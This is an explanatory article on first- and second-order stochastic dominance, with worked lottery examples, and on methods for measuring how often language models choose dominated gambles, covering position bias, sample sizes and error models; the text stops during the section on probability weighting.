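# Stochastic dominance as a test of AI decisions under risk

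## What first- and second-order stochastic dominance mean

Stochastic dominance compares two gambles without knowing much about the person choosing between them. One gamble dominates another when everyone in some broad class of people would prefer it or be indifferent between the two. First-order dominance requires this of everyone who prefers more money to less. Second-order dominance requires it only of those who also dislike risk, so it ranks more pairs of gambles.

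Economists developed stochastic dominance for problems such as investment, where an adviser may know the odds but not how much risk the client will accept. It can also be used to test decisions: if one option is better for everyone who wants more money, a person or language model that picks the other has probably made a mistake rather than acted on an unusual preference. How far that inference goes depends on the exact definitions.

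### Lotteries, expected utility and risk aversion

A lottery, also called a gamble or a prospect, is a list of payoffs with their probabilities. Suppose lottery A pays $0 with probability 0.2, $50 with probability 0.5 and $100 with probability 0.3. Lottery B pays the same amounts with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

The simplest summary of a lottery is its expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. A's expected value is 0.5 × $50 + 0.3 × $100 = $55, and B's is $45. Someone who played each lottery thousands of times would average close to those amounts per play. But few people judge a single gamble by its average alone. Many would rather have $50 for certain than an even chance of $0 or $100, and this preference isn't irrational, even though both options have an expected value of $50.

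Expected utility theory allows for such preferences. It goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in the eighteenth century, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern form in 1944. A utility function u assigns each payoff a number that represents how much it is worth to the chooser. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities, and the chooser takes the lottery with the highest expected utility.

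The shape of the utility function u represents the chooser's attitude to risk. A function is increasing if a larger payoff never has a lower utility, and concave if each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, follow the usual convention of defining a risk averter as a person with a concave utility function. For example, if u is the square root of the payoff, a sure $50 has a utility of about 7.1 and an even chance of $0 or $100 has an expected utility of 5, so the chooser takes the sure $50. If u is the square of the payoff, which is convex, the sure $50 has a utility of 2,500 and the gamble has an expected utility of 5,000, so the chooser gambles. If u is a straight line, the chooser is risk neutral, and expected utility ranks lotteries exactly as expected value does.

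### First-order dominance

The definition of dominance uses a lottery's cumulative distribution, which gives, for each amount x, the probability that the lottery pays x or less. The values for the two example lotteries are as follows.

| Amount x | Probability that A pays x or less | Probability that B pays x or less |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| $50 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| $100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Between these amounts nothing changes, since neither lottery can pay, say, $70, so three rows are enough to check every x.

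Lottery A first-order stochastically dominates lottery B if A's cumulative distribution is never above B's and is below it for at least one amount. A meets this condition because its cumulative distribution is lower at $0 and $50 and equal at $100. The better lottery has the lower distribution because the distribution gives the chance of receiving a given amount or less. A therefore has a 0.8 chance of paying at least $50, compared with 0.7 for B, and a 0.3 chance of paying $100, compared with 0.2 for B. A is at least as likely as B to reach any target amount.

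*PySDTest* (2023), which describes a software package for testing dominance in data, lists two conditions equivalent to A's cumulative distribution being nowhere above B's. The first is that A's payoff is at least B's at every rank, such as the 10th percentile. The second, which is why economists care about the definition, is that A has at least as much expected utility as B under every increasing utility function.

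It is easy to see why in the example. Think of the payoffs as a staircase. Everyone gets at least u(0). The step up to $50 is worth u(50) − u(0), and a chooser who holds A climbs it with probability 0.8. The further step to $100 is worth u(100) − u(50), and the holder of A climbs that one with probability 0.3. So the expected utility of A is

u(0) + 0.8 × [u(50) − u(0)] + 0.3 × [u(100) − u(50)],

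and for B the same sum has 0.7 and 0.2 in place of 0.8 and 0.3. The steps cannot be negative for anyone whose utility is increasing, and A has the larger chance of each, so A comes out ahead. Subtracting the two sums leaves 0.1 × [u(100) − u(0)]. The middle payoff has dropped out, and with it all trace of the chooser's attitude to risk. The cautious square-root chooser scores A at about 6.5 and B at 5.5; the reckless chooser who squares the payoffs scores them at 4,250 and 3,250. They disagree about the sure $50 and agree about this.

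The converse also holds. If A fails the condition, B has higher expected utility under some increasing utility function. *Stochastic Dominance*, a chapter of MIT lecture notes from 2010, gives a short proof. Suppose that lottery A has the higher cumulative probability at some amount x*, and that a chooser cares only about getting more than x*, with utility 1 above that amount and 0 at or below it. The expected utility of a lottery is then its chance of paying more than x*, which is higher for B. This utility function is unusual but increasing, so choosers with increasing utility functions don't all rank A at least as high as B.

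The theorem concludes only "at least as much" because an "increasing" utility function can have flat stretches. A chooser who always prefers more money to less has a strictly increasing utility function. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) notes that if A dominates B and the two distributions differ, every such chooser gets strictly more expected utility from A. Such a chooser is therefore never indifferent between the two.

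According to *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*, researchers used stochastic dominance in various forms as early as 1932 but developed it extensively only from 1969–1970. Quirk and Saposnik's *Admissibility and Measurable Utility Functions* had already tied the ordering to the whole class of increasing utility functions in 1962. Later writers usually credit Hadar and Russell's *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects* (1969) and a paper that Giora Hanoch and Haim Levy published the same year. *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (2013) describes these two papers as independent discoveries, and says they were new in restricting the kinds of decision-maker considered, whereas earlier attempts to simplify choice under risk had restricted the kinds of lottery being compared.

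A lottery that first-order dominates another always has a higher expected value, but a higher expected value does not guarantee dominance. An even chance of $0 or $100 has an expected value of $50, but it does not dominate a sure $40 because it has a 0.5 chance of paying nothing. The sure $40 does not dominate the gamble either, because only the gamble can pay $100. First-order dominance is a partial order, and it leaves many pairs of lotteries unranked.

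### Second-order dominance

Some pairs that first-order dominance can't rank can still be ranked if the choosers all dislike risk. Second-order dominance compares the areas under the cumulative distributions instead of their heights. Let F be option A's cumulative distribution and G be option B's. Option A second-order stochastically dominates option B if the area under F up to t is no larger than the area under G up to t for every amount t, and smaller for at least one t.

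The area up to an amount t equals the lottery's average shortfall below t, counting any payoff above t as a shortfall of zero. For the even chance of $0 or $100, with t at $80, the shortfall is $80 half the time and zero the other half, or $40 on average. The next table gives the areas for this lottery and for two sure sums.

| Up to amount t | $50 for sure | Even chance of $0 or $100 | $40 for sure |
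|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 0 | 12.5 | 0 |
| $40 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| $50 | 0 | 25 | 10 |
| $80 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| $100 | 50 | 50 | 60 |

The sure $50 has the smaller area up to $100, and the two areas are equal from there on, so the sure $50 dominates the gamble at second order. It does not dominate at first order, because the gamble has the better chance of paying more than $50.

In the second-order comparison, the sure $40 is ahead of the gamble at first, level with it at $80 and behind it at $100. Neither dominates the other, so the second-order relation is also a partial order, and two risk-averse people can disagree about this pair. Someone whose utility is the square root of the payoff prefers the sure $40, which has a utility of 6.3 against 5 for the gamble. Someone whose utility is the payoff raised to the power 0.9, which is only slightly concave, prefers the gamble, which has a utility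 of 31.5 against about 27.7 for the sure $40. The second person is not risk-averse enough to give up $10 of expected value for certainty.

Second-order dominance, like first-order dominance, has an equivalent definition in terms of choosers. A dominates B if A has at least as much expected utility as B under every utility function that is both increasing and concave, which *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance* (2024) takes as the standard definition. Someone who cares only about not falling short of some target t has a utility function that rises in a straight line up to t and is flat from there on. That function is increasing and concave, so if every risk-averse chooser finds A at least as good as B, A's average shortfall must be no larger than B's at every t. Conversely, one can approximate any increasing concave function, as closely as one likes, by adding up functions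 of this kind with different targets and positive weights. If A has at least as much expected utility as B under each of these functions, it also does under their sum.

Rothschild and Stiglitz reached the same ordering by asking what makes one lottery riskier than another with the same expected value. They listed several natural answers. The riskier lottery might be the safer one plus noise that averages zero at each payoff of the safer lottery. For example, an even chance of $0 or $100 is a sure $50 plus a coin toss that adds or subtracts $50. The riskier lottery might also be the one that every risk averter likes less. Or it might have more weight in the tails because probability has moved outwards from the middle without changing the mean, which they called a mean-preserving spread. Their main theorem is that these answers are equivalent to each other and to the condition on areas.

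The noise version gives the quickest reason why risk averters agree. At any payoff x of the safer lottery, adding noise with a mean of zero replaces x with a gamble whose average is x. A risk averter's utility function is concave, so the average utility of that gamble is at most the utility of x. Since this holds for every x, the noise cannot raise the lottery's expected utility.

Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997), in a comment also titled *Increasing Risk*, found an error in the proof, in the lemma that builds a chain of mean-preserving spreads from one lottery to the other. They corrected the construction and found that all the paper's conclusions still held. Abe (2024), in *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*, gave a more direct construction for lotteries with finitely many payoffs.

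When the expected values differ, second-order dominance combines the two ways of making a lottery worse, lowering its payoffs and spreading them out. For example, a sure $60 dominates an even chance of $0 or $100, because you can turn the first into the second by cutting the payoff to $50 and then spreading it. The dominating lottery can never have the lower expected value, since every risk-averse chooser must find it at least as good, and risk neutrality counts as a limiting case of risk aversion.

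Equal expected values do not guarantee a ranking either. Suppose one lottery pays $20 or $80 with equal probability, and a second pays $50 with probability 0.8 and $0 or $100 with probability 0.1 each. Both average $50. Against a target of $20, the first never falls short and the second falls short by $2 on average. Against a target of $50, the first falls short by $15 on average and the second by $5. A risk averter who especially fears getting nothing can therefore prefer the first lottery, despite its larger variance, while another risk averter can prefer the second. Rothschild and Stiglitz prove that this happens whenever the comparison of areas changes sign.

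Every first-order ranking is also a second-order ranking, since a cumulative distribution curve that is never higher than another cannot have more area beneath it. Third-order dominance, as *PySDTest* explains, adds the assumption that choosers prefer lotteries whose long tail is on the upper side, and each higher order narrows the class of choosers further. Tests of human and machine choice mostly use the first two orders.

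### Why a first-order violation is an error

A dominance violation is the choice of a lottery that another available lottery dominates, at first order unless stated otherwise. By the theorem above, nobody who maximises expected utility and wants more money commits one on purpose. But expected utility is a contested theory, and a critic could reply that a violation refutes the theory rather than showing that the chooser made a mistake. A more basic argument against violations does not use utility functions.

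Put ten numbered tickets in a hat and draw one. The tickets can settle both lotteries at once.

| Ticket drawn | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | $0 | $0 |
| 3 | $50 | $0 |
| 4 to 7 | $50 | $50 |
| 8 | $100 | $50 |
| 9 or 10 | $100 | $100 |

Counting the tickets confirms that A still pays $0, $50 and $100 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and that B's probabilities are also unchanged. But we can now compare the lotteries without a theory of risk. A pays $50 more than B on tickets 3 and 8 and the same on the other eight, so choosing B can leave you $50 worse off but never better off.

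This method works for every pair ranked at first order. In *Stochastic Dominance*, it consists of drawing a payoff from B, finding its rank in B's distribution, and paying the amount at the same rank in A's. Since A's cumulative distribution is nowhere above B's, that amount is never smaller than the payoff drawn from B. The new payment has exactly A's distribution, so it differs from A only in which tickets pay which amounts.

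In *Exceeding Expectations*, a philosophical defence of stochastic dominance as a general rule of choice, Tarsney (2018) sets out the two premises behind the rule. The first is that an option is worse than another if it does worse in some possible state of the world and better in none. The second is that it makes no difference which of several equally likely states a payoff falls in. Few people would dispute the first premise. The reasoning depends more on the second, and doubts about stochastic dominance focus on it.

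One objection is that real lotteries seldom share a single draw. If each lottery has its own draw, B will pay more than A 24 per cent of the time and A will pay more than B 39 per cent of the time, so someone who chose B may well end up with more money. This counts against the premise only if the chooser cares beforehand how the two payoffs are matched, and it is hard to see why someone who will receive one payoff and never learn the other would care. Choosing B is still a mistake, even if it happens to pay more.

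When the payoffs are tied to something else the chooser owns, a dominance check has to use the chooser's whole outcome, including those other holdings. A policy that pays $100 if the house burns down may be worth more to the owner than a lottery that pays $100 slightly more often but at random. If the rest of the chooser's wealth is uncertain but independent of the lotteries, adding it to both sides preserves any first-order ranking. Tarsney argues that enough independent background uncertainty can also make an option with a higher expected value dominate another when neither dominated before.

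A more philosophical objection concerns outcomes that cannot be ranked against each other. Suppose that life as an artist and life as a banker cannot be ranked, even if one came with a slightly higher salary. The first option gives the life of a slightly better-paid artist on heads and the banker's life on tails. The second gives the banker's life on heads and the ordinary artist's life on tails. The first stochastically dominates the second, since it offers the same chances of the same careers but pays the artist more. Yet whichever way the coin lands, the two options' outcomes are incomparable. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) report that several philosophers hold that an option cannot be better than another if there is no state in which its outcome is at least as good. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears regard this view's conflict with stochastic dominance as a strong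 argument against it. The dispute does not affect lotteries over money, because any two sums can be ranked.

When payoffs are in dollars, the principle is about as secure as any in the field. Tarsney and colleagues place it "among the most widely accepted principles in normative decision theory". They point out that rivals of expected utility also satisfy it, including rank-dependent utility, which weights cumulative probabilities from the best outcome to the worst and so allows attitudes to risk that expected utility rules out. Some theories permit violations, but even under those theories, a procedure that chooses B over A gives up a chance of more money and gets nothing in return.

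Respect for first-order dominance is also a modest requirement. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), an analysis of experimental choices under uncertainty, ranks standards by strictness. The weakest requires that some well-behaved utility function fit all of a person's choices. The strictest compared here requires that the choices fit expected utility. Respect for first-order dominance falls between them, requiring that the fitted function never rank a dominated option above the option that dominates it. A chooser can meet this standard while being extremely cautious, extremely reckless, or inconsistent with expected utility in many other ways.

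### What a second-order violation shows

This argument does not work for second-order dominance. However the sure $50 is matched with the even chance of $0 or $100, the gamble pays more in half of the cases. A person who takes the gamble gives up $50 in the bad half and gains $50 in the good half. Whether that is a fair exchange depends on how much the person values each sum, which a theory of rational choice leaves open.

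Rothschild and Stiglitz show that a utility function respects their ordering of risk if and only if it is concave. So if someone maximises expected utility, wants more money, and strictly prefers a lottery to one that dominates it only at second order, their utility function bends upwards somewhere in the range of the payoffs, which means they like risk over at least part of that range. Many buyers of lottery tickets may be like this.

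Even this inference fails when the expected values are equal. A risk-neutral chooser is indifferent between the sure $50 and the gamble, and may pick either at random. Picking the gamble once shows at most that the chooser is not strictly averse to that risk. Offering a sure $60 instead gives better evidence, because a risk-neutral chooser would take it, and only a liking for risk or a mistake would lead to the gamble. Indifference cannot explain first-order violations, since nobody who values every extra dollar is indifferent between A and B.

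A second-order violation is therefore a departure from risk aversion, and it is a fault only when the chooser was supposed to be risk-averse. An AI system that manages savings for a client who has asked for caution fails its instructions if it takes the gamble over the sure $50. A system with no such instructions may take the gamble because it has a coherent preference for risk, but it would be wrong for either system to choose B over A.

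## How a violation is detected and counted in a model's choices

To measure a model's violation rate, a tester first needs pairs of lotteries in which one dominates the other. A short program can find such pairs using only the definitions of the two dominance orders.

### Checking a pair of lotteries

Take two lotteries, C and D.

1. Confirm that each lottery's probabilities add up to 1, and merge any branches that have the same payoff.
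2. Put every payoff from either lottery into one list, remove duplicates and sort the list from lowest to highest.
3. Go up the list. At each payoff, add up the probability that C pays that amount or less, and do the same for D.
4. Compare the two totals at each payoff. If C's total is never higher than D's and is lower at least once, C dominates D at first order. If the reverse holds, D dominates C.
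5. If neither dominates, go up the list again with areas. Both areas are 0 at the lowest payoff. At each later payoff, add the previous payoff's cumulative probability multiplied by the distance between the two payoffs.
6. Compare the areas by the rule in step 4. The lottery whose area is never larger and is smaller at least once dominates at second order.

Suppose C pays $20 with probability 0.25 and $60 with probability 0.75, and D pays $10 or $80 with equal probability.

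| Payoff | Probability that C pays this or less | Probability that D pays this or less | Area for C | Area for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| $20 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| $60 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 25 |
| $80 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 35 |

C's cumulative probability is lower than D's at $10 and $20 but higher at $60, so neither lottery dominates at first order. The area under C's cumulative probability curve up to any payoff is never larger than the area under D's, so C dominates at second order. If D's top payoff were $60 instead of $80, C would dominate at first order too.

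The areas, too, need to be compared only at the listed payoffs. Between neighbouring payoffs, the difference between the two areas changes linearly, so its largest and smallest values are at the endpoints. Above the highest payoff, the difference stays constant. The arithmetic can be checked in the last row, because the area up to the highest payoff equals that payoff minus the lottery's expected value. This area is $80 − $50 = $30 for C and $80 − $45 = $35 for D.

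Rounding causes most of the practical problems. Computers store decimals such as 0.1 inexactly, so a strict comparison can show a tiny difference between equal values. Whole percentage points or fractions are safer. The program should also use the numbers exactly as they are shown to the model, since rounding a probability for display can create or destroy dominance.

The check is also useful for published test sets. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested whether ten versions of Meta's Llama models had transitive preferences over gambles, meaning that a model which prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Gambles for this purpose normally trade a better chance of winning against a smaller prize, so that none dominates another. But one of the five sets, as printed, contains a 12/24 chance of winning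 4.50, an 11/24 chance of 4.00 and a 10/24 chance of 4.24, and the first dominates the other two. The 10/24 and 11/24 also appear in the same places in another set, so this is probably a copying mistake in the table. If the models were given these gambles as printed, part of the experiment unintentionally tested dominance.

### Where the test pairs come from

Benchmark designers often write questions by hand, or write templates for a language model to fill in. *STEER* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2024) divides economic rationality into 64 elements and provides templates for 49 of them. GPT-4 Turbo generated 24,500 multiple-choice questions from these templates, and the researchers checked a tenth of the questions by hand.

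The paper's main text defines no element for stochastic dominance between lotteries. The closest are consistency of preferences over lotteries, choosing the option with the highest expected utility, and avoiding dominated strategies in games, which involves comparing payoffs against an opponent's possible moves. One sample question asks which of two jobs has the higher expected salary, one paying $82,500 or one paying $75,000 with a 50 per cent chance of a $20,000 bonus. The second is correct, at $85,000. But neither job dominates the other, and a cautious person could reasonably take the first. The question has a right answer only because it specifies the goal, whereas a dominance question needs only the assumption that more money is better.

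The scores in *STEER* are now out of date. GPT-4 Turbo did best of the 14 models, answering 64 per cent of the whole benchmark correctly, while the smallest Llama 2 model got 9 per cent. Neither figure can be converted into a violation rate.

Enumeration produces far more pairs, and the program supplies the right answers. Payoffs of $0, $50 and $100, with probabilities in steps of 0.1, give 66 lotteries and therefore 2,145 pairs. First-order dominance ranks 1,650 of these pairs, second-order dominance ranks another 295, and neither ranks the remaining 200. Many of the ranked pairs are too easy to tell a tester much, such as a sure $100 against a sure $0. In the hardest ones, the lotteries differ only in that a probability of 0.1 has moved from one payoff to the next, which changes the expected value by $5. A tester can sort the pairs by their difference in expected value and sample from every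 level of difficulty.

A grid sample shows how often a model violates dominance on ordinary pairs, but it can miss a rare kind of pair on which the model nearly always does. Automatic search looks for such pairs. Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*, set up the search as a game between a theory and a "falsifier". The falsifier proposes a menu, which is a choice between two lotteries, and a predictive model estimates how likely people are to pick each one. The program then finds the utility function that best reproduces those estimates under expected utility theory. Next it adjusts the probabilities in the menu so that even the best utility function fits worse, and repeats the cycle for up to 50 rounds. A second procedure changes a menu in ways that alter the predictive model's predictions but not those of expected utility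 theory. A final numerical check keeps only the results that no increasing utility function can explain.

Mullainathan and Rambachan first ran this search on simulated choosers whose decision weights need not add up to 1. It found 309 contradictions of expected utility, 83 of which were first-order dominance violations. All but two of the dominance violations came from the most pessimistic of the three settings for the weights. They then trained a small neural network on Choices13K, a public dataset of choices by online workers. Dominance violations made up 753 of the 881 contradictions for lotteries with two payoffs and 1,634 of the 1,982 for lotteries with three.

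The program found dominance without being told to look for it because a single choice contradicts every strictly increasing utility function only if the chosen lottery is dominated. Other contradictions, such as the Allais paradox, appear only when choices from two menus are compared. The program also had many violations to learn from, since Mullainathan and Rambachan report that they occur on 14 per cent of the menus in Choices13K.

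The 753 and the 1,634 count menus on which a network predicts that people would choose badly. They depend on where the search began, so they are not violation rates. Mullainathan and Rambachan paid new participants to choose in 60 of the contradictions, but drew all 60 from categories other than dominance violations. To search for a language model's weak points, a tester would train the predictor on that model's choices instead of people's. The tester would then need to run new trials on the menus the search found, because the search also collects menus on which the predictor is wrong. The violation rate on these menus belongs in a separate column from the rate on the grid, since the search selected them for being difficult.

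### Putting the question to the model

Each question should be asked in a new session, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. Song and colleagues did this in all 60,000 of their trials, which gave each of the ten models 20 ordered pairs from each of five sets, in six wordings and with ten random seeds. Putting many questions into one request is cheaper, but the questions may affect each other's answers. In *JevBench*, Feng (2026) tested 21 models that return probabilities over a fixed list of answers, and found that for two of them the answer to a question depended on the other questions in the batch.

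Each pair should also appear in both orders, because language models are sensitive to the order and labels of the options. If the dominating lottery is always option A, a model that always answers "A" has a violation rate of zero. If each pair appears once in each order, the same model picks the dominated lottery once per pair, so its violation rate is 50 per cent, the rate expected from random choice.

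A partial position bias is harder to detect. Suppose a model answers "A" automatically in 20 per cent of trials and chooses correctly in the rest. It violates dominance in 20 per cent of trials when the dominated lottery is option A and never when it is option B. Its average violation rate across the two orders is 10 per cent, the same as that of a model that misjudges a tenth of the pairs in either order. The tester can tell these cases apart only by reporting the two orders separately. Song and colleagues pooled the two orders before their analysis, which stops the bias from favouring either lottery but hides how large it is.

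When the order of the options is balanced, a model that ignores the question and spreads its answers evenly has a violation rate of 50 per cent in a dominance test, which is no better than guessing. Other measures of rationality can reward such a model. Feng scores models on whether their probabilities for related questions are consistent, not on whether their answers are right. A reference model that gave every answer equal probability, whatever the question, scored 89.4, higher than all 21 real models, which scored between 56.5 and 83.9. Raman and colleagues correct for guessing by subtracting the accuracy of random guessing from a model's accuracy and dividing the result by the accuracy of guessing. With two options, a violation rate of 50 per cent becomes a score of 0, and a rate of 10 per cent becomes 0.8.

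What can be learned from asking a model the same question repeatedly depends on the temperature setting. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one. A lower temperature makes the draw favour the likeliest token more strongly. At temperature 0, which Raman and colleagues used, the software always takes the likeliest token, so the same question normally gets the same answer. A model that gives the right lottery a probability of 0.51 therefore looks as reliable as one that gives it 0.99.

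At higher temperatures, repeated sampling shows the difference. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), for example, ran 100 trials per task on each of six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. If the answer is a single token and the software reports its probability, the tester can get the split from that probability without sampling.

Some replies to open-ended prompts are unusable. In tests by Song and colleagues, one Llama model kept switching between choosing gamble 1, gamble 2 and neither, so they ended the prompt with "I choose Gamble" and let the models add only one token. This makes every reply easy to read, but it also prevents the model from working through the numbers first, which can greatly affect the results. When Raman and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to explain its reasoning, its score for avoiding the certainty effect, a human tendency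 to overvalue sure outcomes, rose from 0.08 to 0.51. A violation rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a model tested without a chance to reason may do better in use.

Refusals and unreadable answers should be counted separately from correct choices and violations. If 100 trials produce 80 correct choices, 10 violations and 10 refusals, the violation rate is 11 per cent of the usable answers. Had the model answered the refused trials, the rate over all 100 would be between 10 per cent, if it chose correctly in all of them, and 20 per cent, if it chose wrongly in all of them. Dropping the refusals without reporting them hides this range, and would most favour models that refuse hard questions more often than easy ones.

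### How much a count proves

A model that commits no violations in a test may still commit them occasionally. If the true violation rate is r and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in 80 trials is (1 − r)⁸⁰. This chance is 5 per cent when r is about 3.7 per cent, so 80 trials without a violation rule out rates above about 3.7 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a good approximation of this upper limit. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent requires 299 trials without a violation.

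When a test finds violations, the true rate may be higher or lower than the observed rate. Eight violations in 80 independent trials give an estimate of 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 5 to 19 per cent by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions. Two models with observed rates of 8 and 12 per cent in a test of this size may have the same true rate.

These calculations assume independent trials, but repeating an item does not give independent evidence about new items. Suppose the 80 trials consist of eight pairs of lotteries, each presented ten times. If the model gives the same answer every time a pair is repeated, the test contains only eight separate observations. Eight observations without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate as high as 31 per cent. The repeats mainly show how reliably the model handles those eight pairs.

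If answers to the same item are partly correlated, the correct figure lies between these extremes. With m repeats per item and a correlation of ρ between them, n trials give about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, the 80 trials above are equivalent to about 15. A tester can't estimate ρ from a test with no violations, because every answer is the same, so it is safer to count items than answers. A tester who has a fixed budget and cares about the rate over all pairs should add new pairs before adding repeats.

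The appendix to Song and colleagues' paper lists ten random seeds, but one number appears twice. The script set the seed before every trial, so if the list is accurate, a tenth of the trials were probably exact copies of others and added no evidence.

Experiments on people have the same problem, because each participant answers many questions. Mullainathan and Rambachan handled it by clustering standard errors at the respondent level. For a language model, the clusters are the items and any templates the test uses.

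### Separating slips from stable violations

A violation rate of 10 per cent can mean that the model makes occasional mistakes on every pair, or that it consistently chooses the dominated lottery in a tenth of them. Taking a majority vote over several answers to each pair removes most of the occasional mistakes but not the consistent ones.

The true-and-error model separates true preferences from errors by comparing the chooser's answers when each question is asked twice. It assumes that the chooser truly prefers the dominated lottery in a share p of cases and the dominating one in the remaining 1 − p. It also assumes that each answer differs from the true preference with probability e, which is below one half, and that errors on the two occasions are independent.

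The two answers differ when exactly one of them is an error. This can happen in two ways, each with probability e(1 − e), so the answers differ with probability

2e(1 − e),

whatever the true preference is. Both answers are violations if the true preference is for the dominated lottery and neither answer is an error, or if it is for the dominating lottery and both are errors. The probability of two violations is therefore

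p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e².

Suppose the answers differ in 18 per cent of cases and both are violations in 57 per cent. The first formula gives e(1 − e) = 0.09, so e = 0.1. (The model excludes the other solution, 0.9.) The second formula becomes 0.81p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.57, so p = 0.7. The chooser truly prefers the dominated lottery in 70 per cent of cases. The plain violation rate is lower, at 66 per cent, because errors sometimes turn a true violation into a correct answer.

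The same method shows whether the violations in the 10 per cent case are slips or stable. If all of them are slips (p = 0, e = 0.1), the tester should see differing answers in 18 per cent of cases and double violations in 1 per cent. If all of them are stable (p = 0.1, e = 0), the tester should see no differing answers and double violations in 10 per cent of cases.

Mullainathan and Rambachan calculated how often people in lottery experiments would have to pick the wrong lottery by mistake if their true preferences followed expected utility. The median error rate ranged from 4.5 to 13.7 per cent across the kinds of contradiction they tested, and a few menus required nearly 20 per cent. A low violation rate on dominance pairs could therefore come from careless mistakes by someone with sound preferences, but a rate well above 50 per cent could not, because mistakes alone cannot make someone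 choose wrongly more than half the time.

Differing answers can also come from changing tastes. Song and colleagues fitted a model in which the chooser draws a new preference ranking for each choice. This is a plausible alternative to the error explanation for most choices between gambles, but it can explain dominance violations only if some of the rankings put a dominated lottery first. A chooser who is cautious on one occasion and reckless on the next still picks the dominating lottery both times.

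The true-and-error model can give misleading results for a language model. At temperature 0, an identical question gets an identical answer, so the estimate of e is zero and every violation looks like a true preference. Position bias can have the same effect. If a model always answers "A" and both repeats of each pair use the same order, it chooses the same lottery both times, and half of the pairs produce double violations. The formulas then give e = 0 and p = 0.5, as if the model truly preferred the dominated lottery in half of the pairs. If the repeats use opposite orders, the model chooses a different lottery each time. No error rate can account for that, because the predicted rate of differing choices, 2e(1 − e), is never more than one half. Four trials per pair, two in each order, are enough to expose the bias.

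### Other explanations for a dominated choice

Mullainathan and Rambachan paid their participants $4 plus the result of one lottery drawn at random from those the participants had chosen, so a careless answer could reduce their pay. A language model is not paid, and it may have no preference to report when asked "Which do you prefer?" Telling the model to choose for a client who wants as much money as possible gives it a definite task. A violation is then a failure to carry out an instruction, which is what most people who delegate decisions to an AI system care about.

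Unclear wording can also produce apparent violations. Song and colleagues told the models that a gamble "can give" a certain sum "with a chance of 7/24", without saying what happens otherwise. Most readers would assume that it then pays nothing, but a dominance question should state every payoff, including zero. The format of the numbers may also matter. Song and colleagues found substantial evidence against one of their two models of transitivity in 11 of 600 cases, six of which used the wording that combined percentages with dollar signs. Eleven cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a good reason to use several wordings. The subject of the question can also affect choices. Raman and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo was worst at maximising expected utility in questions about medical treatments.

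Published items may be in a model's training data. Song and colleagues took three of their sets from an experiment that Amos Tversky published in 1969. The split gambles that lead most people to choose the dominated option are also in print, along with the explanation. A model that has seen a famous item may repeat the textbook answer or the answer most participants gave, and neither shows how it would handle a new pair. Researchers can address this by writing new pairs with the same structure but different payoffs and probabilities, then comparing the violation rates on the old and new pairs.

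More money may not always serve the chooser's goal. Someone who loses a state benefit when their savings pass $2,000 may be right to turn down a lottery that dominates in dollars, because its larger payoffs leave them worse off. The check then has to rank outcomes by how well they serve the goal. A goal with a fixed target causes a milder problem. A person who needs $50 for a train ticket and has no use for more is indifferent between two lotteries that are equally likely to pay at least $50, even if one dominates the other. To find out whether a model is pursuing more money, a tester can include a few choices between sure amounts, such as $50 or $60. If the model takes the $50, its lottery choices can't be used as evidence of how it handles risk.

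## Which decision procedures can pick a dominated lottery

Some decision procedures can never pick a dominated lottery. Others do so only on certain kinds of pairs, and a procedure with random noise can do so on any pair. A tester who knows which pairs each procedure fails on can infer the probable cause of a model's violations from their pattern.

### Expected value and expected utility

The staircase argument showed that a chooser who maximises expected value, or expected utility with a utility that rises with every extra dollar, never picks a dominated lottery. But the proof assumes that the chooser has the right numbers, and a model with a sound decision rule can still misread a lottery. Suppose it overlooks the last branch of lottery A, the 0.3 chance of $100. A then seems to be worth $25 on average, against $45 for B, so a model that maximises expected value and calculates correctly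 picks B, the dominated lottery. The proof also covers only one choice at a time. If the payoffs of two choices are added together, a chooser who makes each choice separately can still end up with a dominated combination. The proof also does not cover rules that trade a lottery's average against its variance. *Modifying the Mean-Variance Approach to Avoid Violations of Stochastic Dominance* (2010) points out that these rules can violate first-order dominance.

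### Weighting each probability separately

People often act as if small probabilities were larger than they are, for example when they buy lottery tickets. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, allowed for this by replacing probabilities with decision weights. A widely used formula for the weights comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

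With γ = 0.61, a probability of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.186, a probability of 0.2 gets 0.261 and a probability of 0.5 gets 0.421. Small probabilities get weights above their actual values, and large ones get weights below them.

Suppose a chooser scores each option by multiplying every payoff by a weight based only on that payoff's probability, then adding up the results. The chooser can take a sure $100 or a lottery with ten equally likely prizes of $91, $92 and so on up to $100. The lottery never pays more than $100 and usually pays less. But each prize has a weight of 0.186, so the ten weights add up to 1.86 and the lottery scores about 178. The sure $100 scores 100, so the chooser takes the lottery.

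The chooser can also make the opposite mistake. An even chance of $100 or $110 is better than a sure $100, but its two weights add up to only 0.84, so it scores about 88 and the chooser takes the sure $100.

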